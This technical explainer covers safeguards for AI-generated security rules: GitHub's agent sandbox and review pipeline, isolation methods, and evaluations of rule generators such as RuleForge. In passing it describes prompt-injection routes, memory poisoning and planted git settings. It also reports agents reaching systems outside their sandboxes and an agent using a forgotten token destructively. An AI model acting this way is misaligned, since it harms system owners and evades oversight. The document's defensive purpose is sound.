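One layer cannot make up for every mistake in another. If a team's settings put a powerful token in the agent's container, the agent will still have the token even when the substrate isolates the container correctly.

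### The agent's container, its credentials and its network

The agent runs in a container, a group of processes with its own view of the files and the network. Its GitHub token allows only reading. Coding agents also need compilers and other programs, and many of them stop working in a bare container. GitHub therefore makes the virtual machine's programs visible inside the container as read-only files, and hides selected folders behind empty ones. The agent can still write to the home folder and the temporary folder. Many command-line tools store their tokens in the home folder, and the PocketOS agent got its token from a forgotten file, so a team that runs its own set-up steps before the agent starts should check what those steps leave behind.

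The agent has to call a language model, which requires a key from the model's provider. GitHub keeps this key in a separate container, the API proxy, which adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them. Another container, the gateway, holds the credentials for outside tools and starts each tool in its own container. The agent reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. If a prompt injection causes the agent to print every setting it can find, the output should not include the model key or the tool credentials.

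Hiding a key behind a proxy does not prevent its use. GitHub warns that the API proxy is not a barrier against other code in the agent's container, so a malicious program that the agent downloads could presumably send requests to the model at the owner's expense. Similarly, if a proxy held a firewall's password and forwarded every request it received, the agent could change any rule without ever seeing the password.

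A filter limits the container's web traffic to a list of permitted domains. The program that sets up this filter drops its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent. A rule generator might need a vulnerability database and a few threat feeds on its list, but never the firewall's administration address. Blocking that address makes a stolen firewall password useless from inside the container. The filter is less effective against leaks because it allows or blocks requests by destination, and data could leave through a permitted site that accepts uploads.

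In public repositories, GitHub's gateway also filters what the agent reads, by default removing text from anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. This blocks the attack that Khan demonstrated against Cline, in which a stranger's bug report could steer the agent. The filter protects a generator much less when its job is to read strangers' threat reports, so it matters more that such a generator cannot install anything.

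### One pull request through the write buffer

A read-only agent delivers its work through a write buffer, which holds its requested changes until a separate process checks and applies them. GitHub calls its version Safe Outputs. The *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026) requires that the agent never hold a token with write permission and that its requests pass to the next job as stored files, not over a network connection or through shared memory.

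Suppose an agent has corrected the "../" rule so that it decodes `%2e` before matching. It wants to open a pull request, a proposed change that people can examine before it becomes part of the main version. The request goes through these steps:

1. The agent saves the new rule in its own copy of the repository and calls a tool named `create_pull_request`. The tool checks that the request has the required fields and adds a line to a file. The agent gets a reply that its request succeeded, but this only means that the tool recorded it.

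```
{"type": "create_pull_request",
 "title": "Decode %2e before matching ../",
 "body": "The old rule missed encoded dots."}
```

2. The system exports the agent's changes as a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed. A program replaces any known passwords or tokens in the output files with masked text, and the job uploads the results to GitHub's storage.

3. A detection job downloads the patch, the request and the original prompt. It runs a second AI agent that looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and changes outside the task. This agent has no write permission and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail ends the workflow before anything on GitHub has changed.

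4. A separate job with write permission checks the request. The specification puts the checks in a fixed order: the format, the number of requests, the text, any links, the target repository and any references to other items. A request that fails one of them never reaches GitHub's programming interface.

5. The same job examines the patch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives default limits of 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes. Some files get extra protection, including lists of software dependencies, workflow files and the files that instruct agents. Depending on the settings, the job may refuse a patch that touches them, hand the decision to a person or let it through.

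6. The job applies the patch to a new branch, a separate line of development that starts from the latest main version. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, it starts from the older version that the agent used and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. It then opens the pull request, by default as a draft, and the agent cannot override that setting.

The corrected rule is now a candidate. The agent's program ended before the job with write permission began, so the agent could not react to a refusal by trying another way in.

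The detection job is the least certain of these steps. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. A prompt injection that steers the agent could also steer the detection job, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared its authors' mistaken definition. The limits on number, size and file type do not depend on a model's judgement. GitHub's *Example* adds that the system rejects any type of action the team has not declared in its settings, even if the agent's request is valid.

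None of these checks test whether the rule works well. A rule that blocks every customer's stylesheet fits in one small file, contains no secrets and would probably pass them all. By default, a pull request opened this way does not start the project's automated tests, so a team that wants its rules tested before review has to turn that on.

### Which outputs take effect without review

A pull request normally waits for someone to merge it into the main version, but many other outputs listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, such as comments, labels, closed bug reports and edited release notes, take effect as soon as the write job has checked them. An experimental output merges pull requests once they meet certain conditions. Teams can also arrange for an agent's pull request to merge automatically. The system withholds automatic merging and requires an independent review in some cases, such as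 when the detection job raises a caution. GitHub notes that successfully requesting a review does not prove that the repository's rules require a person's approval. The team has to set that rule in the repository itself.

A generator whose own job is read-only can still change live systems through the outputs it is permitted to make. Many projects use labels to start other workflows, so adding a label can start one, and GitHub suggests blocking labels that begin with "~" for this reason. Another output starts a workflow directly, from a list the team has approved, and can pass it settings such as "staging" or "production". If a listed workflow installs firewall rules, the generator can install them without ever holding the firewall's password. A team therefore has to trace everything each permitted output can trigger, because checking the generator's own permissions would miss these effects.

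Agents can review pull requests too, and they can approve them unless the team restricts their reviews. GitHub recommends allowing only comments. Teams can also use a staged mode, in which the system shows what it would have done without doing it.

### What the design leaves to the user

GitHub's specification describes eight threats and the risk that remains after its defences against each. An agent under prompt injection can still write something plausible and harmful while staying within its limits. Secret masking works well for known passwords but less well for new formats. A list of permitted repositories gives no protection if someone adds the wrong repository. Anyone who can alter the source repository can rewrite the workflow and remove its limits, so GitHub relies on the team to require reviews of changes to it.

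A less obvious threat comes from notes that agents may keep from one run to the next. If a run that reads strangers' text can write to the same notes as a trusted run, an attacker can plant false information that a trusted agent later acts on. GitHub keeps a separate store for each level of trust and lets information flow only from the more trusted to the less trusted. A rule generator that remembers which addresses it has judged malicious would need the same arrangement.

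The other threat is to the trusted side of the boundary, where a component that holds a GitHub token runs git in folders the agent can write to. Git reads a settings file in each repository, and some settings name programs for git to run. An agent under an attacker's control could plant such a file to make the trusted component run the attacker's program with access to the token. GitHub defends against this by reading only one harmless setting while it searches for the right folder, and by fully trusting the folder only after checking it against the list of permitted repositories. Files written without bad intent can also cause failures, as one did in Cloudflare's proxy. An installer therefore has to treat the generator's files as hostile input even if it never runs the generated code.

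GitHub sells the system, and its documents describe how the system should behave. They are useful as a design but do not measure how well the system withstands attack.

### Ways to run generated code for testing

The stage 3 tests have to run the candidate, and a faulty or malicious one should not be able to harm the machine it runs on (the host). The main isolation methods differ in how much of the host they expose. A program normally reaches files, the network and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give the program control of the host.

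| Method | What it shares with the host | What it costs | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | Very little speed or memory | Rules and tools that the team mostly trusts |
| System-call filter | The kernel, except for the calls the filter refuses | Almost no speed, but someone must work out which calls the program needs | Programs with a narrow, predictable job, usually inside a container |
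| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel, behind a substitute that answers most calls itself | Slower file and network operations, and some programs fail | Untrusted Linux programs on machines that cannot easily run virtual machines |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Memory for a second kernel and a short start-up time | Code that may be hostile |
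| WebAssembly | One process on the host, and only the functions the host supplies | The team must compile the code to a special format, and many libraries do not work | Small, self-contained functions such as a parser or a filter |

Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel, and AWS's Firecracker runs small virtual machines. A WebAssembly module cannot open a file or a network connection unless the host provides a function for doing so.

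Most generated detection rules are data, not programs, so a container is usually enough to isolate them. The main danger is a pattern so slow to match that the rule engine stops responding, which time and memory limits can contain. Generated patches and scripts can do anything the sandbox permits, so a small virtual machine is safer for them.

Software that runs inside the kernel has to be tested in a virtual machine, because a container shares the host's kernel. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed the kernel, so testing it in a container would have crashed the host. Because the sensor was a Windows program, the test would have needed a full Windows virtual machine rather than a small Linux one.

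Methods can also be combined. GitHub's design, for example, puts containers inside a virtual machine. An agent that broke out of its container might reach the tokens in the proxies, but it would still be inside the virtual machine, and the tokens with write permission belong to later jobs.

No method in the table would have protected the PocketOS database if the sandbox had contained the token and a network route to Railway. The agent sent a valid request with a valid token and did not break out of anything, so strong process isolation would not have changed what the token allowed.

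### Checking the isolation from outside

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, sometimes because people had misconfigured the isolation. Such mistakes are hard to notice from inside a sandbox because the agent's commands still work and its tests still pass. The settings file may list exactly the domains the team intended while a second network route bypasses the filter. An agent under an attacker's control can also alter any log it can write to. GitHub's system therefore records network traffic at the firewall, model requests at the API proxy and tool calls at the gateway, all outside the agent's container.

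A team can test the network filter by running a simple program in the sandbox in place of the agent, with the same settings. The program tries to contact a server that the team owns and has left off the permitted list, and the team then checks that server's log for the request. An error message inside the sandbox is weaker evidence that the filter works, because the request may have arrived even if the reply was lost, and a single request caused the PocketOS incident.

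Credentials need a similar test. From another machine, an engineer tries each token the generator can read to see whether it can change a dummy rule on a spare firewall with the same access settings as the live one. Every attempt should fail. If PocketOS had tried its domain token on a disposable volume, it would have learned in a minute what the token could do. The team can also leave a fake token in the sandbox and set an alarm for any attempt to use it, which would reveal an agent that searches for credentials.

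The tests need repeating whenever someone changes related permissions. At Cloudflare, the query that wrote the feature file began returning different results after a permissions change, though nobody had edited the query that day.

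## Limiting what a generated component can do once it is live

A component can pass every test, satisfy its reviewer and still do harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty rule did. The risk grows with volume. If the gates catch 99 of every 100 bad rules and a generator writes 1,000 bad rules a year, ten will still go live. Limits on live components reduce the harm from those ten, even if nobody predicted the fault. For example, a rule that can only raise alerts cannot block a customer's request, however many harmless requests it matches.

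### Fixed templates and free code

A component's form limits what it can do. Suricata, a free intrusion detection system that can also block traffic, accepts rules in its own rule language and scripts in Lua, a small programming language. A rule specifies conditions and one of a few actions, while a script can compute anything the environment it runs in allows. Templates are more restrictive than either because the generator only fills in the blanks.

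Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, describe a laboratory prototype that uses templates. A language model interprets each Suricata alert and matches it to items in a US government catalogue of security controls. The model does not write the new rule. An ordinary program takes a value from the original alert, such as the name the visitor's browser gave (the user agent), and puts it into a fixed template. An invented template of this kind might look like this:

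```
alert http any any -> <server> any (msg:"AUTO <name>";
  http.user_agent; content:"<value>";
  classtype:<class>; sid:<number>; rev:1;)
```

A prompt injection that misleads the model cannot change the text of such a rule, but the attacker still chooses the value, which comes from the attacker's own request. The program has to neutralise quotation marks and semicolons, which have a meaning in the rule language, or a crafted user agent could add conditions to the rule. An attacker could also send an attack under the user agent of a popular browser and get a rule that matches everyone who uses that browser, much as Autograph produced signatures for Internet Explorer.

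Templates also reduce coverage. ACE produced rules for only three of eight simulated attacks, because the other alerts contained nothing suitable to fill into a template. In Li and colleagues' GRIDAI prototype, the model writes the whole rule, and a tool then checks the format and replays an attack sample. That model can combine conditions that no template covers, but it can also write anything the rule language permits, so the other limits matter more.

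### A pattern that takes too long to match

Many rules contain a regular expression, which describes the text to look for. In `.*.*=.*`, the dot means any character and the asterisk means any number of repetitions, so the pattern matches "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, uses this pattern to show how a harmless-looking expression can use up a computer's processing power.

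Suppose the text is `x=x`. A common type of matcher lets the first `.*` take all three characters, finds nothing left for the equals sign, gives one character back and tries again. This is called backtracking. The second `.*` can take whatever the first gives back, so the matcher tries many ways of dividing the text between them. It needs 23 steps for `x=x`, 33 for `x=xx`, 45 for `x=xxx`, and 555 when there are 20 x's after the equals sign. These four figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. If the formula holds for longer text, 2,000 x's would take about four million steps.

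Failed matches can take even more steps, because the matcher must try every possibility before it can fail. If the pattern also requires a semicolon at the end and the text has none, `x=x` takes 90 steps and the text with 20 x's takes 5,353. Failed matches are the common case, because most traffic is harmless and doesn't match most attack rules.

A linear-time matcher avoids the problem by tracking every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. Graham-Cumming's diagram of `.*.*=.*` has five such positions. After the first `x`, the matcher could be in either of the first two repetitions. The equals sign lets it reach the end of the pattern and match. It reads each character once and updates at most five positions per character, so the text with 2,000 x's needs at most about 10,000 updates. Ken Thompson published the method in 1968.

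docs.rs' *Crate regex*, the documentation of a matcher for the Rust programming language, gives the worst case as O(m × n), where m is proportional to the size of the pattern and n to the size of the text. The matcher achieves this by leaving out several features, including look-around, which makes a match depend on the text before or after it, and backreferences, which require an earlier piece of text to appear again. For generated rules this is usually a small price, since the generator can rewrite a pattern that the matcher refuses. A team still needs to cap the length of patterns and of the text they search, because a huge pattern is slow even in linear time.

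A team that keeps a backtracking matcher can stop each match after a fixed number of steps, but it then has to decide how the system handles a request whose match did not finish. If the system treats that request as harmless, an attacker can get past the rule by padding a request until the matcher reaches the limit.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

On 2 July 2019, a pattern of this kind, written by an engineer rather than a generator, took down Cloudflare's service for websites worldwide for 27 minutes. It was part of a rule meant to detect cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in visitors' browsers.

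A colleague approved the change, and it passed the tests at 13:37 UTC. The tests sent many requests through the firewall to check which it blocked, but did not measure processor time. Logs from earlier test runs showed no slowdown with the rule. At 13:42 an automatic process released the rule to the whole network, which normally took seconds. Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The rule was in log-only mode and blocked nothing, but every machine still had to run its pattern on real requests. Processor use rose to nearly 100%, and Cloudflare reported that traffic fell by 82% at the worst point.

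While working to reduce the firewall's processor use some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed its protection against patterns that use too much processor time. A resource cap therefore needs its own test, such as a deliberately slow rule that the system must stop.

Cloudflare also had an off switch for the whole web firewall. At 14:02 the team proposed using it, but they could not do so until 14:07 because the login service for their internal tools ran on the failing network. Some engineers had also lost their access because they rarely used the control panel. Traffic was back to normal two minutes after the team used the switch. However, the switch turned off thousands of good rules along with the bad one, and customers had no web firewall until 14:52. The normal rollback would have been slower because it required two complete builds of the firewall.

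Cloudflare restored the missing cap on CPU use, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules and planned to move to a regular-expression engine with guaranteed limits on running time. Either the cap or the new engine would probably have contained the fault, whether a person or an AI wrote the pattern.

### Limits on where a rule applies and what it may do

Generated rules should be easy to tell apart from hand-written ones. Suricata identifies each rule by a number, and *Signature ID Allocation Ranges*, from the rule supplier Emerging Threats, reserves 1000000 to 1999999 for local use. ACE gives its generated rules a reserved range of numbers, a fixed class and a label that begins with "AUTO", so an engineer can list or remove all of them without touching anyone else's. Suricata's *Meta Keywords* states that rule numbers must be unique within a group, so the release process should assign them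 rather than leaving the choice to the generator.

A separate file or rule group serves the same purpose and can have its own permissions. AWS Shield, for instance, keeps the rules it writes automatically in their own group. But labeling or grouping a rule doesn't limit what it can do, so a rule marked "AUTO" can still block every request.

A validator should refuse generated Suricata rules that use the pass action, even if they look less dangerous than rules that block. By default, Suricata considers pass rules first, then drop, reject and alert rules. When a pass rule matches, Suricata stops scanning the packet, and on a TCP connection it lets the entire exchange through. A generated pass rule could therefore override every hand-written rule that blocks the same traffic.

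The same order lets engineers protect important traffic from a generator's mistakes. A hand-written pass rule for the company's payment provider would override a generated rule that blocks it. But Suricata would also stop checking that provider's traffic for attacks. A safer arrangement is to keep a list of addresses that no generated rule may block. The release process checks generated rules against this list, and the generator cannot edit it.

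Many generated rules never need to block traffic, and limiting them to alerts prevents direct harm to users. However, a slow pattern can still stop the machine, and a noisy rule can make useful alerts hard to find. By default, Suricata keeps at most 15 alerts per packet and discards the rest by priority, so too many alerts from generated rules could displace one from a hand-written rule.

A rule can also be limited to the assets it is meant to protect. A rule for a flaw in Jira should apply only to the servers that run Jira. The release process can fill in those servers' addresses from the company's inventory, so a mistake in the pattern affects only Jira users. The release process can also prevent generated rules from applying to the login page and the network that engineers use for repairs. The inventory has to be up to date, or the rule will miss new servers.

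An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. It suits rules that block an address, because the address may later pass to someone else. When ACE found nothing more specific in an alert about a port scan, it fell back on the scanner's address, which Ceesay and colleagues warn may be forged, shared or temporary. A rule like this might expire after a few hours, while a rule for a software flaw should last until every vulnerable copy is patched. The machine that applies the rule should check the date itself, so that the rule still ends if the connection to the release process fails. Expiry is risky if nobody reviews rules before they lapse, since an attacker may wait for a rule to end.

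Engineers should have separate off switches for a single rule, for everything from one generator and for the whole product. They also need a way to reach these switches when the product itself is down. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare set up backup login methods for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

### What ACE's deployment test checked

Ceesay and colleagues tested ACE on two virtual machines, one of which ran Suricata under Windows. The three attacks that led to rules produced six in total, and the researchers report a deployment rate of 100%. They measured this by checking that each rule appeared in the rules file on the Windows machine. They do not report checking whether Suricata loaded the rules or whether repeating an attack triggered them.

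A rule in the file may have no effect. Suricata's *Command Line Options* lists an option that makes the program exit if it meets an error while loading rules, which implies that it otherwise keeps running. On Linux, an engineer can query the running program for the rules that failed, using the commands in Suricata's *Interacting via Unix Socket*. Windows does not support that connection, and according to Suricata's *Rule Reloads*, the Windows command that requests a reload does not return the result, so someone has to check the log. The log can be misleading too, as *Rule reload*, a 2015 bug report by Ish that has since been closed, showed when Suricata logged "rule reload complete" after loading no rules.

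ACE's false positive rate of 0% was measured on three harmless activities: an ordinary web request, a download and a domain name lookup. Rules that wrongly flagged half of all harmless activities would still pass three independent tests one time in eight, and rules that never loaded would always pass. The rules based on the host field of a web request are also open to some doubt, because that field names the website the visitor wants to reach. Without a further condition, those rules would match every request to the attacked site.

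*RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which describes another generator of Suricata rules, sets a stricter standard. A rule must have valid syntax, match the traffic it was generated from and raise no alerts on harmless traffic. Ceesay and colleagues present ACE as a proof of concept and leave rollback, fuller validation and human approval to future work. They describe no expiry date or off switch for ACE's rules.

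### Loading a generated file safely

The program that receives a generated file should treat it as untrusted input, even if it comes from the company's own release process. It should check the size before reserving memory, then the format, the number of entries and the range of each value, and refuse the file if any check fails. It should also keep the last good version to fall back on.

A program can change versions without interruption, as Suricata does when it reloads its rules. It builds a second detection engine from the new rules while the first continues to process traffic, then swaps the two and deletes the old one. This briefly takes extra memory. If the new engine fails to build, the old one remains in place. Going back after the swap requires a copy of the old rules on disk.

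A file may also crash the program that loads it before any error handling can run. If the program restarts and reads the same file, it will crash again. To prevent this, the machine can write a marker to disk before it tries a new file and remove the marker once the program has run normally for a while. If it finds the marker when it starts, it loads the last good version instead. The waiting period matters because a file that loads correctly may still crash the program on the first unusual request. If the machine marked every file as good as soon as it loaded, a bad file could replace the only safe copy.

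When a new version fails to load, Cloudflare now keeps using the last good one wherever possible, which it calls "fail stale". If a bot feature file were unreadable, as one was in November 2025, the old file would stay in use. This is the best choice for most detection rules, since a list that is an hour old still catches nearly everything it did before. It is less suitable for a change that withdraws access. If a company dismisses an employee and the new access policy fails to load, the last good version still lets that person in.

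### Failing open and failing closed

If there is no usable earlier version, or the program fails for another reason, the system can fail open, which lets traffic pass unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Cloudflare chooses between the two case by case. Its bot detection fails open because the company considers missing bot scores much better than websites that do not load.

Suricata's *Exception Policies* describes mostly the opposite default for a sensor that can block traffic. Such a sensor drops the affected traffic in situations such as reaching a memory limit, encountering a protocol error, or first seeing a connection partway through. A sensor that only monitors traffic ignores these conditions.

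The right choice depends on what an unchecked request could do and whether the service has other protection:

| Component | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bot scores for a public website | Open | A few extra bots do less harm than an outage |
| Web firewall in front of patched software | Open | The software can resist most attacks itself |
| Web firewall in front of software with a known, unpatched flaw | Closed | The rule may be the only protection |
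| Access policy for salary or medical records | Closed | Nobody can take back records that a stranger has read |

Attackers who know how to make a component fail can exploit it whether it fails open or closed. If a firewall fails open, they can crash it and then send the real attack. If it fails closed, the crash alone takes the service offline. When a component fails open, an alarm and a time limit help keep the temporary gap from becoming permanent. When it fails closed, engineers need an emergency route that does not depend on the failed component.

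Failing open also requires a value that later rules treat as "unknown". When Cloudflare's older proxy failed open in November 2025, it returned zeros that looked like real bot scores, so some customers' websites blocked visitors.

### Running generated code with few rights

Generated code needs tighter limits than a generated rule does. One approach is to check the code when it loads and refuse any program that the checker cannot prove safe. Linux does this for eBPF, which many security tools use to run small programs inside the kernel that filter packets or monitor processes.

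Before an eBPF program runs, the kernel's verifier follows the paths the program could take, tracking the type and possible range of each variable's value. It rejects the program if any path could read memory outside the permitted area, use an uninitialized variable or loop forever. Code that read the 21st item of a 20-item list, as CrowdStrike's sensor did, should therefore be rejected. The program may also call only approved kernel functions.

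The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because it cannot prove them safe or they are too complex for it to examine. A language model can usually rewrite such a program until it passes, but the rewriting may change what the program does. The verifier has had bugs that let a hostile program take over the kernel, so it is not enough for code from an untrusted source. It also has no information about a program's purpose, so it will accept a memory-safe packet filter that drops every packet.

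The other approach is to run the code as a tightly restricted plug-in. Suricata's *Lua Scripting for Detection* describes scripts that examine traffic and return 1 for a match or 0 for none. They have no access to files or the operating system. Suricata's sample settings limit each script to 500,000 instructions per call and 500,000 bytes of memory. Data that a script stores stays in memory between calls and counts towards the memory limit. If a script stores too much, its later calls fail, so an attacker who can make it store data might be able to disable the detection.

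The memory cap has itself caused a failure. A user reported that junk requests from malware crashed Suricata 8.0.2, and a developer at OISF, the foundation that maintains the program, linked the crash to the cap. Suricata worked again with a higher limit.

The plug-in's restrictions do not make its answer correct. If a blocking rule relies on a script that always returns 1, the rule blocks all the traffic it covers. A script could probably also spend a long time on one pattern match while using very little of its instruction allowance, because Lua's usual instruction counter does not count work inside built-in functions, and Suricata permits `find`, which uses a backtracking matcher.

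## Automated tests of a candidate

A generator can produce far more candidates than a team has time to read, so programs have to discard most of the bad ones first. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computing. A format check takes a fraction of a second and replaying a recorded attack takes a few seconds, while searching billions of recorded requests takes far more computing. When a candidate fails, the generator usually receives the reason and can try again.

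### Syntax, attack samples and harmless samples

The easiest test is to load the candidate into the program that will use it. Suricata, for example, has an option that reads a rules file, reports any rule it cannot parse and exits. If the candidate is a structured file, a schema check compares it with a list of permitted fields and values, which catches errors such as a misspelt field name or an impossible port number. Neither test shows whether the candidate works as intended. A web firewall rule that blocks every request containing "/" has valid syntax but would block all traffic, because every web request contains a slash.

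Next, the test program replays known attacks and checks that the rule matches them. This catches rules that never match anything, perhaps because they inspect the wrong part of the message. The "/" rule passes this test too, since it matches every attack, but it fails when the program replays harmless traffic. A team needs both kinds of sample, because a rule that matches nothing would pass a test on harmless traffic alone. Gaps in either sample let bad rules through. The "../" rule, for example, passes unless the harmless traffic includes a stylesheet. An attacker who can predict future traffic can also get a harmful rule past any recording.

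*RuleAutoPilot* measures what each of these tests adds. Its system takes a recording of network traffic from malware running on an isolated machine and removes traffic that harmless programs also produce. A language model then writes Suricata rules for what remains. If a rule fails a test, another agent tries to repair it, up to three times. The evaluation ran the system with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families. It compared the generated rules with the Emerging Threats rules that matched the same recordings.

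P is the share of connections flagged by the generated rules that the expert rules also flagged. R is the share of connections flagged by the expert rules that the generated rules also flagged. The combined score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), is 1 only if both sets of rules flag exactly the same connections.

| Tests in use, with repairs | F1 | Rules that load | Rules that match their own malware recording | Harmless recordings that set off an alert |
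|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 81.8% | 72.1% | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.456 | 85.2% | 71.5% | 0.091% |
| Syntax and malware replay | 0.537 | 85.2% | 80.9% | 0.128% |
| Syntax, malware replay and harmless replay | 0.539 | 85.3% | 81.1% | 0.006% |

The syntax test made more rules usable but barely changed the score. The malware replay improved the score most, but it also raised the false positive rate by about 40%, to above that of untested rules. This was probably because some repairs loosened rules so much that they also matched other traffic. Testing against the harmless recordings then removed about 95% of the false positives without reducing detection.

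Even with all three tests, 95 recordings had valid rules that flagged none of the connections the expert rules flagged. A malware recording also contains ordinary background traffic, and a rule that matches any of it passes the replay. Some of these rules may still have been good, because the score penalises a rule that recognises the malware by a different but equally valid sign. The false positive rate was measured on harmless programs running on test machines, so it could be quite different on a busy office network.

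### How RuleForge tests a web rule

RuleForge, the Amazon system that Garg and colleagues describe, adds a judging model and recorded production traffic to these tests. It works from the templates of Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Each template describes one flaw and gives examples of malicious requests. A program downloads the templates every week and ranks the flaws, giving priority to those that attackers already exploit.

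For each flaw, a language model writes five candidates in parallel. The system varies the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, so that the candidates differ. Each candidate gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure. Garg and colleagues report that this works better than writing a single candidate. However, passing the tests is somewhat weaker evidence that a candidate is correct, because with up to 25 attempts, one may fit the test requests by luck.

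The same model writes the test requests, seven malicious and three harmless, based on the examples in the template. A rule passes if it classifies at least eight of the ten correctly. The system tolerates two errors because the model sometimes labels its own test requests wrongly. This allowance is generous with only three harmless requests, since a rule that catches all seven attacks can flag two of the harmless requests and still pass. A rule that flags everything fails by only one error.

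A judging model then assesses the rule without running it. RuleForge uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which reads the rule and the description of the flaw and estimates two probabilities:

- How likely is the rule to miss some of the malicious requests in the description?
- How likely is the rule to look for something that merely tends to accompany the flaw?

The system subtracts each answer from 1 to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score. Suppose the judge puts the chance of missed attacks at 0.4 and the chance that the rule relies on a feature that merely accompanies attacks at 0.2. The rule then scores 0.6 for sensitivity and 0.8 for specificity, and it passes because the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7. The specificity threshold is higher, which fits the team's priority of not marking ordinary users as attackers.

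If a score is too low, the judge's explanation goes into the prompt for the next attempt, which helps the generator more than a bare failure would. One rule was meant to detect SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. The judge's explanation was that the rule's pattern would match any query parameter containing a single quote, so it would flag a customer's search for the name O'Brien.

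Rules that pass the judge are then tested on a sample of Amazon's production web traffic, which holds up to five billion randomly chosen records a month. A rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses. The system checks these addresses against threat intelligence, including data from MadPot, Amazon's own system for observing attackers. More than 70% of them must have a record of malicious activity, so a rule that matches 100 addresses could pass even if 29 of them belonged to ordinary visitors.

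Real traffic contains oddities that no model would generate, so this test can expose false positives that the ten requests miss. But reputation describes the sender rather than each request, and an address with a bad record may also send harmless requests. The lower limit of 10 is a problem for new flaws, because a correct rule for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet would match too little traffic and apparently fail the test.

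The test also leaves out rules that inspect the body of a request, which carries forms and uploaded files. Garg and colleagues consider the risk of false positives highest among the rules that the test covers. The "../" rule is a counterexample. The test would leave it out because it searches the whole request, yet it wrongly blocks the customer's stylesheet, which is sent in the body.

Finally, each surviving rule goes to Amazon's security engineers as a separate code review. The team limits the number of flaws that RuleForge processes so that the reviewers can keep up.

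### RuleForge's results

Garg and colleagues tested the judge on 100 generated rules and report an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that the judge scores a randomly chosen good rule above a randomly chosen bad one about 75% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5. The calibration error was 0.17. This is the average gap, across groups of rules with similar scores, between a group's average score and the share of its rules that were good. A score of 0.8 might therefore mean that between about 63% and 97% of such rules are good.

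A rule counted as "good" here if it passed the address test, so no person decided which of the 100 rules were right. The result shows that the judge can save computing by partly predicting the outcome of a computationally intensive test. It cannot reveal mistakes that both the judge and the address test miss.

The researchers also ran RuleForge twice on the same fifty vulnerabilities. In one run, whether a rule passed depended only on the ten synthetic requests, and the generator received only the number it had got right. In the other, the judge scored each rule and the generator received the judge's explanations. The second run produced as many correct rules as the first, with 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses.

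The abstract presents the 67% as a result from production, but the experiment behind it covered only these fifty vulnerabilities. The first of the two runs had neither the judge's verdict nor any detailed feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from simply showing the generator which requests it had got wrong. The paper reports only percentages, so the number of bad rules could have fallen from 30 to 10 or from 3 to 1.

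Their findings about how to question a judge are probably the most useful part for other teams. The generator always rated its confidence in its own rule between 0.7 and 0.9, which did not help separate good rules from bad. The judge did better when asked how likely the rule was to have problems than when asked how likely it was to be correct. Questions modelled on what human reviewers look for also worked better than general ones about false positives and false negatives.

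The researchers compared the judge's reasoning with that of experts on nine rules. It agreed with the experts on six, but on the other three it was too confident and missed limitations they had pointed out. The researchers say nine rules are too few to establish a rate. They also warn that the judge belongs to the same model family as the generator and may favor rules that resemble its own. A newer model might judge better, but it could have the same bias.

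In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge had a 336% productivity advantage over people writing rules by hand. This figure again comes without counts, and it measures rules produced, not attacks caught. The experiment with ten flaws described in ordinary prose gives a rough idea of quality when there is no template. The model could refuse if it had too little information. It wrote eight rules, and human reviewers considered four of them usable, some only after minor changes.

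### Other measurements of generated rules

The best test of a new detection rule would compare it with a good rule for the same attack, but no such rule exists for a new attack. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) therefore used attacks that human-written rules already caught. They work for Sublime Security, an email security company, and tested ADÉ, its agent for writing detection rules. They removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's knowledge base, gave the agent a malicious email that the rule would have caught, and had it write its own. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails collected over 14 days, in which human experts had labelled the emails that the rules matched.

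The published results cover 11 pairs of rules. In total, ADÉ's rules matched 740 malicious emails and 16 harmless ones, while the human rules matched 3,345 and 66. (An email that matched several rules counts more than once.) The researchers point out that ADÉ's rules produced far fewer false positives, but false positives made up almost the same share of all matches, at 2.1% for ADÉ and 1.9% for the human rules. The main difference is that ADÉ's rules caught fewer malicious emails. For one kind of business fraud, ADÉ's rule found 35 and the human rule 1,557.

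The comparison puts ADÉ at a disadvantage because it saw only one email per rule, while the human authors knew many examples. But Sublime's scoring method favours ADÉ. It averages the share of a rule's matches that were malicious and the share that were both malicious and found by no other rule. ADÉ's rule for fake voicemail messages found six malicious emails with no false positives and scored 0.917. The human rule found 304 with 40 false positives and scored 0.826. A gate based on this score would have ranked ADÉ's rule higher, even though it missed almost all the malicious emails that the human rule found.

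Sublime's rules usually flag an email for further checks rather than block it, so missed attacks may matter more to the company than a few false positives. Each generated rule cost between $1.51 and $5.13 in model fees, far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

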